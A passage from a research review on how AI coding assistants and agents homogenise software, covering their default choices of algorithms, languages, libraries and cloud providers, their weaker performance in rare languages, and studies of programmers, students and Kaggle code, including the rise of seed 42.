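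Differences in project details may not keep programmers' solutions varied. Narula and colleagues found that prompts with an irrelevant cue often produced less variety than prompts with no cue. For calculating Fibonacci numbers, in which each number is the sum of the previous two, 35 percent of the programs stored only the latest values when the prompt had no cue, compared with 68 to 84 percent when it had an irrelevant one. This method is efficient, but the cue gave the model no reason to prefer it.

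The original tests did not reveal these differences. When Narula and colleagues added two stress tests, one with a larger Fibonacci number and one with a very deep tree, 26.5 percent of the simple recursive programs failed or ran out of time. When the prompt named an algorithm, the program used it in 118 of 120 runs on three tasks, and every program passed its tests. That rate is far higher than the 34.7 percent in *DivAlgo*, probably because these were textbook algorithms and the models were stronger, while *DivAlgo* used contest problems where the named approach might be hard to apply.

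Neither study included programmers, who can reject or rewrite what a model suggests. Narula and colleagues cite research in which developers often accepted suggestions after little review. Developers who do that get whichever algorithm results from the model's defaults and the project's details.

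## Tests of which languages, libraries and tools models choose

An algorithm usually stays inside one function, so a programmer can replace it fairly easily, but changing a project's language, library or outside service may mean rewriting much of its code. Assistants can favour popular tools through preference, by picking them when the request names none, or through ability, by writing code that works more often with them, whoever picked the tool. Preference matters to people who leave the choice to the assistant, while ability also matters to people who have already decided, because an assistant that keeps failing with their chosen language gives them a reason to abandon it.

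### What models from 2023 and 2024 preferred

Twist and colleagues tested the library preferences of eight models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They took 525 Python tasks with reference solutions, left out any task that named the library its solution used, and told the models to use an external library. NumPy, a numerical library, appeared in answers to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution didn't use it. Pandas, which handles tables of data, appeared in 58 percent of tasks. Polars, a newer library similar to pandas, never appeared.

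Each model used only 32 to 39 libraries across all the tasks, but the reference solutions used only 34, so the small count probably reflects the tasks more than the models. Twist and colleagues instead see it as a lack of diversity, since thousands of Python libraries are in wide use. The overuse of NumPy is better evidence of bias, although a program that uses NumPy unnecessarily can still be correct. The pattern was much the same when the researchers reworded the instruction about external libraries.

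The models also strongly favoured certain libraries for new projects. Twist and colleagues asked each model 100 times to write the initial code for a web server. Flask, a framework from 2010, appeared in 88 percent of the answers, and FastAPI, a faster-growing one from 2018, in 9 percent. The favourites sometimes differed between models. For a deep-learning project, Claude 3.5 Sonnet used PyTorch every time, while GPT-4o-mini used TensorFlow, a rival library, in 97 percent of answers.

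To test language choice, the researchers picked five projects poorly suited to Python, such as a trading platform that must react very quickly. Python was still the most common language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project. The paper's figure of 58 percent is the share of these combinations, not the share of programs written in Python. No answer used Rust, a language designed for speed and memory safety.

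When Twist and colleagues asked the models to rank the best languages for the same five projects, the top recommendation matched the language they used most in only 7 of the 40 combinations. The models seldom ranked Python highly and sometimes left it out. Their training had evidently covered the alternatives, but they did not offer them when asked for code. This resembles the earlier finding that models can use less common algorithms if the prompt asks for something different. A programmer could therefore ask for a comparison of languages first and then name the chosen one in the request for code.

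Python's lead was larger in the models' answers than in public code. It first had the most contributors on GitHub only in 2024, but the models used it in 90 to 97 percent of their answers to ordinary programming tasks. Twist and colleagues suspect that model developers give Python extra weight in training data or in post-training. Another possible reason is that code following a short request in plain English is Python much more often than code in general is. If so, even a model that copied its training data without bias would use Python in these tests more often than its share of public code would suggest.

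### How well models work with rare languages

In *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants*, Gu, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested how well five models program in nine languages. (The Matthew effect is the tendency of those who already have an advantage to gain more.) The models attempted 3,011 problems from LeetCode, a site for practising programming, and the researchers submitted each program once to the site's automatic judge. The table gives the percentage of programs that passed for three of the models and six of the languages.

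| Language | GitHub projects with over 100 stars | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 185,000 | 79.8 | 67.9 | 42.0 |
| Java | 125,000 | 79.4 | 68.6 | 45.5 |
| Go | 45,000 | 76.8 | 50.2 | 39.2 |
| Rust | 38,000 | 71.2 | 51.8 | 24.0 |
| Erlang | 1,200 | 24.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Racket | 450 | 20.8 | 17.1 | 2.0 |

Go and Rust have about a third as many well-known projects as Java, yet DeepSeek-V3, the strongest model, did nearly as well in them. Success dropped sharply in Erlang and Racket, which have about a hundredth as many projects as Java or fewer. Beyond a certain amount of training code, more seems to add little, and a stronger model seems to need less to reach that point.

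Most failures in the rare languages were basic errors. For example, 2,824 of Gemini 2.5 Flash's 3,011 Erlang programs did not compile. The gap between Python and Erlang was wider on harder problems. DeepSeek-V3 solved 683 of the 765 easy problems in Python and 378 in Erlang. It solved 426 of the 720 hard problems in Python and 33 in Erlang. Some of the gap may come from models memorizing solutions, because programmers have published far more LeetCode solutions in Python than in Erlang.

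The researchers found a similar gap between stacks, the sets of frameworks and tools that a project combines. They had three coding tools build 17 common applications, such as a ticket-booking site, on six stacks. They wrote no code themselves and only passed error messages back to the tool. Established stacks, such as one built on the Python framework Django, often worked within three attempts. A stack using the Rust framework Actix often took more than five attempts or never worked. In a separate test, mainstream stacks typically needed one or two rounds of correction, while less common ones often needed five to ten.

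These results all measure success rates, not adoption. Gu and colleagues suggest a feedback loop in which developers move to the tools that assistants handle well, whose use then generates more training data. They did not observe developers making that choice, and they acknowledge that developers also consider other factors, such as how fast the finished program runs.

Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2026), in *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*, tested how uncommon a language must be before models fail at it. Four models, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, solved 59 to 89 percent of 227 hard problems in Python and Java. In five less common languages, including Racket, Haskell and Lua, they solved 27 to 84 percent, so the best results were close to those for the popular languages. In Gleam and MoonBit, which are so new that the models had seen almost none of their code, they solved 0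 to 1 percent. Further training on the little code that exists helped more than adding examples and documentation to the prompt.

Later models still did badly in languages with almost no training code. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 80 problems in esoteric languages, which are deliberately odd. The best models solved all 80 in both Python and JavaScript, but their highest score in any esoteric language was 11.2 percent, in Befunge-98. The oddness probably explains part of the drop, since a Befunge program runs in several directions across a grid instead of line by line. Gleam and MoonBit are much more like ordinary languages, so newer models may well do better in them.

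### What coding agents choose

Amplifying tested more recent models, running them as agents inside real project folders. Its customers are makers of developer tools, and it advises them on changes to documentation and positioning, so it benefits if they believe that agents' choices matter. It also selected the projects, categories and prompts.

In the February 2026 study, Ong and Vikati used 100 open-ended prompts, such as "i need a database, what should i use", in four small new projects. They ran three Claude models three times each and identified a main tool in 85 percent of the answers. In July, Amplifying published results for the same prompts with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5.

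In some categories, Fable 5 almost always chose the same tool. Amplifying could extract a pick from 55 of its answers about automated testing and release, and all 55 chose GitHub Actions, a service that can test a project automatically after each change. All 21 answers about payments with an extractable pick chose Stripe. These samples are small, though, and a model that picked Stripe 87 percent of the time would still pick it in all 21 answers in about one test in twenty.

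The most common choice overall was for the agent to write its own code instead of using an outside product. This made up 11 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.5's picks, 13.7 percent of Opus 4.6's and 21.4 percent of Fable 5's. For caching, the share rose from 0 to 57 percent. Opus 4.8, whose training data end in the same month as Fable 5's, reached 20.5 percent, which suggests that the change is not limited to one model. However, Amplifying tested the older models in February and Opus 4.8 in June, so changes to the Claude Code program could explain part of the rise.

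A Claude model also labelled which tool each answer had picked. Ong and Vikati checked 50 answers labelled as custom code and found about 80 percent of the labels correct, so the true shares of custom code are probably somewhat lower.

### Favourites that are not the most common tools

The models favored several established tools, including GitHub Actions and Stripe, but not others, which suggests they don't simply repeat whatever is most common in public code. Redux has long been a standard way for web pages built with React to keep track of their data, but neither Fable 5 nor the three Claude models tested in February ever chose it. Those three had learned about Redux, since they mentioned it 23 times, but Fable 5 did not mention it at all in this category.

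Models differed in whether they chose Prisma or Drizzle, two tools that connect JavaScript programs to databases. Prisma dates from 2019 and Drizzle from 2022. In the new web project, Sonnet 4.5 picked Prisma 79 percent of the time, Opus 4.5 picked Drizzle 60 percent of the time, and Opus 4.6 always picked Drizzle. Fable 5 chose Drizzle 13 times and Prisma once, while Opus 4.8 still sometimes chose Prisma. By contrast, the older models that Twist and colleagues tested tended to use established libraries and neglect newer ones.

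Ong and Vikati attribute the change to more recent training data. This fits the popularity account if popularity means a tool's share of recent projects of the same kind, which may differ greatly from its share of all public code. Drizzle may also be better for small new projects, which would make the change a case of payoff bias. We can't tell from the pick counts which explanation is right.

The agent's working conditions also seem to affect its choices. In one React project, Fable 5 wrote its own login code and explained that Supabase, an outside service, "needs an account and API keys only you can create". Hand-written code works immediately, without a person having to sign up for a service. Reinforcement learning could strengthen the habit of writing code instead of using such services if agents train in closed environments where they can't open accounts, though Amplifying's data don't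 test that.

The models can therefore converge strongly on a tool that isn't the most widely used. In the theory of conformist copying, a better new tool struggles to spread because it starts below the adoption threshold. An assistant that usually chooses the new tool could carry it past the threshold quickly, because many programmers delegate the choice to the same model. The new tool could replace the established one just as quickly, whether or not it is better. Projects started in the same months could look very alike, even though those started with Sonnet 4.5 would contain different database tools from those started with Opus 4.6.

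Custom code reduces dependence on a few suppliers, since each project has its own copy, but the copies may resemble one another. All 16 of Fable 5's hand-written caches kept data in the program's own memory, discarded each entry after a set time, and came with a note naming Redis as the later replacement. Hand-written login systems also carry security risks, which the section on wrong common patterns covers.

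### How often models agree

If every assistant had the same favourites, it would make little difference which one a programmer used. The table shows how often different agents gave the same top answer. The first two rows come from studies already described. The others come from *What Kimi K3 & GLM-5.2 Actually Choose*, in which Ong and Vikati (2026) put 60 questions to Claude Sonnet 5 and two Chinese models, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, each running in its maker's own agent.

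| Agents | Compared by | Same top choice |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 248 prompts | 80% |
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) and Codex (GPT-5.3) | 12 tool categories | 58% |
| Pairs of Sonnet 5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, in English | prompt and project | 59–63% |
| Pairs of Sonnet 5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, in Chinese | prompt and project | 45–52% |

Agents from two different companies gave the same answer to a question about tools around 60 percent of the time, almost as often as GLM-5.2 did when asked twice. When Ong and Vikati repeated their questions, Sonnet 5 gave the same top answer 79 percent of the time, Kimi K3 70 percent and GLM-5.2 65 percent. All three agents agreed on 47 percent of the English prompts.

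Claude Code and Codex had the same top choice in seven categories, according to Ong. In six of them, it was to write custom code instead of buying a product, and in the seventh it was Grafana, an outside tool that displays system records. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 agreed on whether to build or buy in 95 percent of cases, but on the exact tool in 80 percent. Agents agree most on small conventions, such as the six paired choices in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, where all four agents had the same defaults.

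The models may agree because some developers train their models on other models' answers. Ong and Vikati looked for signs that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 had learned their preferences from Claude and found none. The two Chinese models agreed with Claude about as often as with each other. On 48 earlier prompts where Claude and Codex had reliably disagreed, Kimi K3 matched Claude 22 times and Codex 18 times, and GLM-5.2 matched Claude 11 times and Codex 14. Ong and Vikati stress that these results don't show how anyone trained the models. Shared public training data could produce the same pattern.

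Differences in how people ask also create some variety. In the February study, rewording a question changed Claude's most frequent pick about a quarter of the time. Asking in Chinese instead of English had a larger effect on some choices, raising the share of each model's picks that went to companies from mainland China from less than 2 percent to between 20 and 31 percent. Often the models kept the Western product and added a Chinese one, for example because Google's service for sending notifications doesn't reach Android phones in China. Fable 5's top tool also changed from one type of project to another in 13 of 20 categories.

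### Cloud providers and the models' own makers

Models' preferences among cloud providers affect where a company's money and data go. *The Invisible Hand* (2025) reports tests of seven models on programming tasks that need an online service. For speech recognition, more than 78.7 percent of the programs used Google's services. In some other areas, no single provider appeared in more than half of any model's programs. The strength of the default therefore varied by type of service, as it did in the Amplifying studies.

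Some of the largest differences between agents involve products that belong to their makers. Anthropic acquired Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, in December 2025. Claude Code recommended Bun in 63 percent of 30 answers, and Codex recommended it in 13 percent. OpenAI acquired Statsig, a service for switching features on and off for chosen users. Codex recommended Statsig in 27 percent of 75 answers, while Claude Code mentioned it in 28 percent but never recommended it. The agents also differed on Cloudflare for running code on distant servers, which Codex recommended in 49 percent of answers and Claude Code in 9 percent.

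Ong warns that these gaps don't show that ownership caused the preference, because documentation and training data could produce the same pattern. The Chinese models are a useful comparison because their makers own neither product. On the prompts where Claude and Codex disagreed, Statsig appeared in 17 to 24 percent of the Chinese models' answers about feature switches. That is close to Codex's rate, so Claude's failure to pick Statsig looks more unusual than Codex's tendency to pick it. Bun appeared in three or four of each Chinese model's ten answers, a rate between Claude's and Codex's. These samples are very small and come from a single run.

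The clearest case of self-preference is in the choice of a language model. When Ong and Vikati asked which company's model an application should use, Claude Code named Anthropic in all 60 answers, in English and in Chinese. In English, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 never named their own makers, and Kimi K3 recommended Anthropic most often. In Chinese, each named its own maker in about half of its answers but named a rival, DeepSeek, more often.

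Each model ran inside its maker's program with instructions that outsiders can't see, so the preference may come from those instructions rather than from training. If so, a company could widen its assistant's choices by rewriting the instructions, without training a new model. Product design can also determine which tools an assistant chooses. Amplifying found that Dots, OpenAI's personal agents, default to OpenAI's own platform, powered by Cloudflare, when they build applications.

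### Existing projects and unfamiliar libraries

Most everyday work involves no new choice of tool. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025), which is unconnected with Amplifying's studies, examined 26,760 changes that five kinds of coding agent had proposed to established projects. Only 1.3 percent added a library that the project did not already have. Across all the changes, the agents imported 3,988 different external libraries. Twist and Zhang contrast this variety with the narrow range in the earlier tests of models alone.

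The two results are compatible. The 1,832 projects already used many different libraries, and the agents mostly worked with those. The 345 changes that added libraries brought in 1,119 different ones, although much of that variety came from a few changes that created whole new projects. Twist and Zhang's study therefore supports Amplifying's finding that the project strongly influences the choice, but it doesn't test how strong the agents' defaults are when nothing guides them.

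However, where a convention appears in a project can influence an agent more than how often it appears. Zhu and colleagues built a small web service with three files for the resource that the agent had to extend and three for a similar resource elsewhere in the project. When the two groups of files followed opposite conventions, the agents adopted the convention of the nearby files in 347 of 360 runs and that of the other group in 13. In some settings, moving a single example from one nearby file to another raised its adoption from 0 to 100 percent. Neither a count across the whole project nor a rule of following the majority would have predicted these results.

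Written instructions were more reliable than examples. When all the existing code followed one convention and the researchers wanted another, a written rule produced correct code in the new style in 59 of 60 runs, compared with 38 of 60 for a code example. In four real open-source projects, a rule in the file that the agent reads automatically raised success from 0 to 117 out of 120. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) found such a file in the main folder of only 26.3 percent of 22,854 popular, active projects. These files don't necessarily cover libraries or design choices, so this figure is an upper limit on the share of projects that override the defaults in this way.

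Programmers can also direct an agent to a tool that is missing from its model's training data. In *Perhaps not Boring Technology after all* (2026), Simon Willison, a programmer who writes regularly about language models, reports excellent results with his own brand-new tools after telling the agent to read their help text first. In his experience, agents also work well in projects whose libraries are private or too new to be in the training data, because they study existing examples, run their own code and fix what fails. He had expected agents to push him towards well-known technology but says they haven't.

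This is one experienced programmer's account, not a controlled test, but it fits the other evidence. Giagnorio and colleagues gave their models one attempt and no way to run the code. Gu and colleagues let agents correct their errors, but those agents started new projects without examples to study. Willison's agents had documentation or existing code to learn from and used newer models. Reading and testing still take extra time and computing on each task.

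Willison treats what models recommend unprompted as a separate question, and cites Ong and Vikati's February study as evidence that they have strong preferences. He also notes that projects have begun publishing "skills", which are packages of instructions that show an agent how to use a tool. Prisma, which Opus 4.6 never chose, is one of these projects. A skill helps an agent use Prisma once someone has installed it, but a developer who has never heard of Prisma will still get whichever database tool the agent prefers.

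## Experiments with programmers who use an assistant

Tests of models leave out the programmer, who can turn similar suggestions into varied solutions by rejecting some or combining them with other code. Usage records show how often programmers do this, and a few studies compare their finished solutions.

### How much suggested code people keep

Early assistants completed the line or function that a programmer was typing, and programmers turned down most suggestions. Programmers at Meta accepted 22 percent of the suggestions from the company's own assistant, CodeCompose, according to *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026). Those at ZoomInfo accepted about a third of GitHub Copilot's, according to *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025). *Predicting Developer Acceptance of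 AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) compared accepted and rejected suggestions and found that the accepted ones came from developers and projects with higher past acceptance rates.

Programmers keep more of what agents write. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 real sessions from more than 700 public repositories. About 59 percent of the agents' code went into a commit. People deleted about 30 percent and rewrote roughly 3 percent by hand, and the agents themselves replaced about 8 percent, usually after the user objected. In half of all turns, users corrected the agent, reported a failure or interrupted it.

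How much variety this restores depends on where the replacement code comes from. Suppose that 70 percent of programmers working alone would choose a common cache, and that an assistant proposes it 95 percent of the time. If people keep 60 percent of the proposals and replace the rest with their own choice, the common cache ends up in 85 percent of projects. Two projects drawn at random then match about 75 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent without the assistant and 91 percent if everyone accepted every proposal. If people reject a proposal and simply ask the same assistant to try again, they are likely to get the common cache anyway. (The figures are illustrative, and the records count lines of code, not choices of technique.)

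Programmers are also letting agents write more of their code. The share of sessions in which an agent wrote more than 99 percent of the committed code rose from under 20 percent in February 2026 to over 50 percent in the most recent months. The developers in this dataset volunteered to publish their sessions, so they may differ from other users.

### Twenty programmers with and without Copilot

The experiment in *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance* directly compared the variety of solutions that people wrote with and without an assistant. The participants were 20 university students, mostly postgraduates, with 3 to 12 years of programming experience. Each solved four Python tasks, two alone and two with Copilot Chat, which ran OpenAI's GPT-4.1. One task in each pair was algorithmic, with a limit on running time or memory, and the other was a system design task, such as a calendar application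 that handles scheduling conflicts. Half of the participants started with Copilot. Participants had about 15 minutes per task but could take longer.

Two raters judged whether the idea behind each of the 80 solutions was correct, even if the code didn't run. They rated the idea fully correct in 32 of the 40 solutions written with Copilot and 18 of the 40 written without it. The code ran without errors in 35 of the solutions written with Copilot and 19 of those written without it. Participants working without Copilot could not search the web or read documentation, and many had a sound idea but couldn't remember the Python needed to finish it. The experiment compares Copilot with no help, but programmers without an assistant normally look things up. Since they often find the same popular answers, ordinary unassisted work may be less varied than the unassisted work in this experiment.

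The researchers measured variety by using an embedding model to calculate each solution's average distance from the other solutions to the same question in the same condition (with Copilot or alone). They kept only solutions with a fully or partly correct idea. For algorithmic tasks, the average distance was 44.9 percent lower with Copilot. When they randomly shuffled the condition labels within each question 1,000 times, a difference this large came up in only about 5 of the shuffles.

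However, the comparison covers very few solutions. There were four algorithmic questions, assigned to participants at random. The group sizes in this table are inferred from the published percentages of distinct ideas per participant. Distances are missing where a group had only one solution.

| Question | Solutions, alone / Copilot | Distinct main ideas, alone / Copilot | Average distance, alone / Copilot |
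|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 4 / 2 | 3 / 1 | 0.361 / 0.231 |
| A2 | 8 / 6 | 4 / 2 | 0.223 / 0.112 |
| A3 | 7 / 1 | 3 / 1 | – |
| A4 | 1 / 11 | 1 / 3 | – |

Only A1 and A2 allow a comparison, and Copilot's figure for A1 comes from a single pair of solutions. There are only 15 ways to split six solutions into groups of four and two, so even the most extreme result on A1 would occur by chance about once in 15 shuffles. The statistical support comes mainly from A2, where the two groups had at most 14 solutions between them. Any difference in difficulty between the questions would also affect the correctness results, because most people who solved an algorithmic task with Copilot got A4, while only one person working alone did.

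The form of the solutions may also have exaggerated the difference. Without Copilot, 21 of the 40 solutions were pseudocode, plain-language descriptions or unfinished or faulty code, and the researchers included these in the comparison when the idea was sound. They chose an embedding model meant to match solutions that use the same approach in different forms. If it did this imperfectly, the same algorithm could look different when one participant wrote it in Python and another in prose.

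Copilot did not clearly reduce the number of distinct ideas. Two researchers identified the main idea in each solution and found 18 distinct ideas in each condition. The paper's totals by task type add up to 20 ideas for people working alone and 19 for those using Copilot, and its counts for individual tasks add up to 25 and 22. An idea that recurs in several tasks may count only once in the larger totals, which would explain why these sums differ. None of the comparisons is statistically significant, and a larger group tends to produce more ideas anyway. The researchers interpret the results to mean that people using Copilot had about as many ideas between them, but that more of them chose the same few.

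For system design tasks, the average distance was 15 percent higher with Copilot, which could easily be chance. The distance rose on two of the four questions and fell on the other two. With between two and ten solutions per group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect in either direction. Professionals also use assistants for design in different ways. In *The Role of LLMs in Collaborative Software Design* (2026), 18 pairs of software professionals had 90 minutes to design a system. Some pairs didn't use the language model at all, some used it as a source of information, and others had it produce the design. These differences could help keep designs varied.

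### Who has the idea

Participants spent significantly less time generating ideas when they had Copilot. One said in an interview, "I could just stop thinking at any moment." The researchers grouped participants by which parts of the work they did themselves. The eight who devised their own approach and had Copilot write the code produced 0.72 distinct ideas per solution. The three who let Copilot propose the approach and then checked its work produced 0.42, and the five who relied on it throughout produced 0.66. This suggests that an assistant narrows solutions less when the programmer chooses the approach. But participants chose how to work, so those who devised their own approach may have been the ones who already had an idea.

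The researchers had also switched off Copilot's automatic suggestions. In pilot sessions, these often gave people nearly complete solutions before they had started to think, and participants complained that this limited them. The main experiment may therefore understate the effect of an assistant that offers code unasked. Current agents are also far more capable than GPT-4.1 and can build whole features, so users have more reason to let them choose the method.

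Several known cognitive biases could make people accept the first method they see. *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) groups 90 biases into 15 categories, including a preference for defaults. It gives the example of a developer who expects to solve a path-finding problem with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method, and so accepts it from the assistant without considering others. Showing alternatives might help. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions* describes work by Oertel and colleagues in which encouraging developers to look beyond the first suggestion improved the quality of the code they adopted without slowing them down. That result is about quality rather than similarity, but it fits the finding that models can often produce approaches they don't offer first.

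### Students with the same assignment

Classroom studies have more participants but usually no comparison group. In *Tracing Prompt-Level Trajectories to Understand Student Learning with AI in Programming Education*, Shao, Feijóo-García and colleagues (2026) studied 146 students who had one 50-minute class to write a number-guessing game in Python. The students could use ChatGPT or any other language model, and submitted their conversations along with their code.

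The students' prompts had little of the variety that might keep their work different. During their conversations, 135 students asked for a complete solution, 92 pasted in the assignment and 123 pasted in the partly written program the instructor supplied. Only 14 described the task in their own words. 119 students submitted the generated code word for word, and 10 submitted code that had little in common with it. When Shao and colleagues grouped the programs using embeddings, two groups of similar programs each accounted for about 45 percent of the class.

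The researchers acknowledge that the supplied program would have made the students' work alike even without an assistant. Students who copied a complete solution produced by a single prompt had a median grade of 113 out of 130, compared with 103 for those who mostly wrote their own, though final course grades did not differ significantly. Professional programmers seldom receive identical written instructions, but their companies may give agents similar tickets or specifications.

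Students copied less in *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?* (2025), where researchers monitored students' use of ChatGPT. After students consulted it, 54.3 percent of the submissions that the researchers checked by hand did exactly the same thing as the generated code. The average similarity between submissions and generated code was about 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Larger, open-ended projects may stay varied in their main ideas while their presentation becomes more uniform. *Code Is Cheap. Show Me the Talk* (2026) describes 23 final projects from a data visualisation course in which students used AI coding tools. The instructors thought the projects were more complete and polished than those from the previous course. They also noticed new recurring features, such as grids of cards and pages dominated by large numbers, each of which appeared in eight projects. These are the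 instructors' impressions, and the features concern appearance more than underlying design.

### Writing and other creative work

Experiments on writing have many more participants and show a similar trade-off. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories. Some worked alone, while others could see either one story idea from GPT-4 or up to five. Independent readers rated stories by the group offered up to five ideas as 8.1 percent more novel than unassisted stories and 9 percent more useful, a measure of how publishable they seemed. The least creative writers gained the most. Access to AI ideas also made stories more similar to the average of the other stories in their group. As a share of the range of similarity scores among unassisted stories, the increase was 10.7 percent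 for writers offered one idea and 8.9 percent for those offered up to five.

Later studies mostly agree, but the average effect is modest. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026), a review of 19 studies with 61 results, found that AI use made creative work slightly but significantly more alike. A conference version, *Generative AI makes creative output more homogeneous* (2026), puts the effect at about a third of a standard deviation. The Copilot experiment may have found a much larger reduction partly because it was small, since small studies often overestimate the effects they detect.

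How people use the AI can reduce or prevent the loss of variety. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) extended Doshi and Hauser's experiment by using 300 plots generated with ten different AI personas, and the varied plots reduced the convergence. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) passed stories through a chain of planning, writing, reviewing and revising. When AI did every step, the stories were more creative but less varied than when people did. Having one person do the planning increased variety without reducing creativity, and the gain lasted through the later AI steps. Having a person do the revising also increased variety but reduced creativity. If programming works the same way, choosing the method before involving an assistant would preserve more variety than editing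 its code afterwards. This matches the pattern among the Copilot users who devised their own approach.

### After the assistant is gone

No published experiment appears to have tested whether programmers' solutions remain more alike after they stop using an assistant. In the closest study, *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024), Liu, Zhou and colleagues gave 61 students creative tasks, such as listing unusual uses for an everyday object, on seven consecutive days. About half had ChatGPT from the second to the sixth day. Everyone worked without it on the first and seventh days and again about a month later.

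On the sixth day, the average similarity of the listed ideas was 0.53 in the ChatGPT group and 0.38 in the other group. A day later, without ChatGPT, it was 0.36 and 0.33, and a month later it was 0.39 and 0.33. Liu and colleagues found the difference after a month statistically significant and interpreted it as a lasting loss of variety. The evidence for that is weak, because the follow-up used only one object, a sponge, and a second measure, of how widely the ideas were spread, showed almost no difference on the seventh day. A lasting habit should have been easiest to detect that day, so the later gap could be specific to the sponge task.

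Programmers could respond differently, because they may keep using techniques they learn from an assistant. In the Copilot experiment, half the participants worked alone immediately after working with Copilot, but on different problems, so they had little opportunity to reuse its solutions.

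## Measurements of published code before and after assistants spread

The experiments with programmers were short, and most were small. Archives of public code contain work that many thousands of people finished and released over several years, but they seldom record who used an assistant.

### The spread of seed 42

The most detailed study, by Burtch, uses programs from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests. Everyone in a contest works on the same data and prediction task, so differences between their programs reflect their own choices rather than differences in the task. Burtch analyzed 61,565 Python programs from 28,926 people in 285 contests between 2019 and mid-2026. He left out practice contests without prizes and programs that contestants had made by copying someone else's.

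About 41 percent of the programs set a random seed. When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, roughly 42 percent of the seeded programs used 42 as the seed. By May 2026, 91.9 percent did. The seed is a useful tracer because few programmers would have switched to 42 to get better results.

The paper is inconsistent about how fast the number spread. According to its text, the share of 42 rose by 0.31 percentage points a month before ChatGPT and by 0.92 afterwards. But the fitted equation in its table is

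share = 42.4 + 0.315 t + 0.165 Post + 0.918 (t × Post)

where t is the number of months since ChatGPT's release, and Post is 1 after the release and 0 before. The last coefficient is the change in the monthly rise, so the rise after the release is 0.315 + 0.918, or about 1.23 points. Over the 42 months to May 2026, that rate predicts a share of 94 percent, while 0.92 predicts only 81. The observed share of 91.9 percent fits the faster rate much better. The rise therefore roughly quadrupled, and the text understates it.

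Burtch found a similar change outside the contests. In a sample of Python files from 19,938 machine-learning projects on GitHub, more than 70 percent of the files that set a random seed used 42 by early 2026. These dates are less exact because each file is dated by the month its project began.

Neither curve reveals how the number spread, because conformist bias and many people copying one source can look the same.

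### Wording and approach

A seed is one small detail, so Burtch also compared whole programs. He compared their wording by counting the words and pairs of adjacent words in each program, giving extra weight to those that few programs contain. He compared their approaches with an embedding model built for finding code that does a particular job. Before both comparisons, he removed comments and replaced every seed with the same placeholder, so the spread of 42 could not make the programs look more alike.

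He tested the two measures on 25 artificial programs that combined five machine-learning methods with five styles of naming variables. Programs with the same method but different names were 0.03 apart on the approach measure and 0.75 apart on the wording measure. Programs with different methods but the same names were 0.27 apart on approach and 0.10 apart on wording. The measures can therefore separate method from naming when the methods are clearly different. The test does not show whether the approach measure picks up smaller differences, such as two ways of preparing the same data.

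For each contest, Burtch kept every participant's last program before the deadline, then calculated the average distance between pairs of programs and the programs' effective rank. The effective rank estimates the number of independent directions in which the programs vary, using the same kind of formula as the Vendi score. Burtch calculated it from random samples of 50 programs per contest.

| Measure | Level at ChatGPT's release | Change in monthly trend afterwards | Statistically significant |
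|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance, wording | 0.777 | −0.0017 | yes |
| Average distance, approach | 0.556 | −0.0007 | no |
| Effective rank, wording | 33.5 | −0.160 | yes |
| Effective rank, approach | 25.2 | +0.044 | no |

Over 42 months, the change in trend adds up to a 9 percent smaller distance in wording and a 19 percent lower effective rank than the earlier trends would have given. The measures of approach show no clear change, but they do not rule one out. The margin of error for distance in approach includes a monthly decline of 0.0021, which is larger than the measured decline for wording. Measurements with a second embedding model also showed no significant change, which makes a large convergence in approach less likely.

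Burtch then divided the wording into parts. Variable names, library names, function calls and the names of functions' settings all converged. Among function calls, the convergence came from those that load, rearrange or plot data. Calls to machine-learning algorithms did not converge significantly.

Library names converged at least as fast as any other part of the code. Burtch counts them as wording, but programs also depend on libraries, and a library's faults affect every program that uses it. The paper's main conclusion is that only the expression of solutions became more alike, but that expression includes the choice of library, which has practical consequences.

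### How far assistants explain the convergence

An influx of beginners who rely heavily on AI might have made the average Kaggle program more conventional. To test this, Burtch looked only at people who had entered a contest before ChatGPT existed and compared each person's later programs with their earlier ones. By the first half of 2026, the veterans' wording had moved significantly closer to other contestants' wording, by 0.032 on the distance scale. Their approaches had moved by only 0.002, which was not significant. Newcomers alone therefore can't explain the convergence.

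In a second test, Burtch looked for traces of AI in comments, the notes in a program that the computer ignores. He trained a classifier to tell comments that contestants wrote before ChatGPT from comments written by four language models. On ten contests kept out of the training, it labelled 1.7 percent of the human programs and 87 to 96 percent of the models' programs as AI-written. The share of contest programs labelled AI-written grew from about 1 percent to about 17 percent by mid-2026.

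Contestants were 12.5 percentage points more likely to use seed 42 when their comments scored as fully AI-written than when the comments scored as fully human, after adjusting for the person and the contest. This supports the idea that assistants spread the number, but accounts for little of its rise. If the share labelled as AI-written grew by 16 points, this effect explains about 2 points of the roughly 50-point rise in the use of 42. The classifier probably misses most AI use, since people can delete or rewrite comments, and undetected AI use in the comparison group would make the effect look smaller. Contestants may also have copied 42 from one another's published programs.

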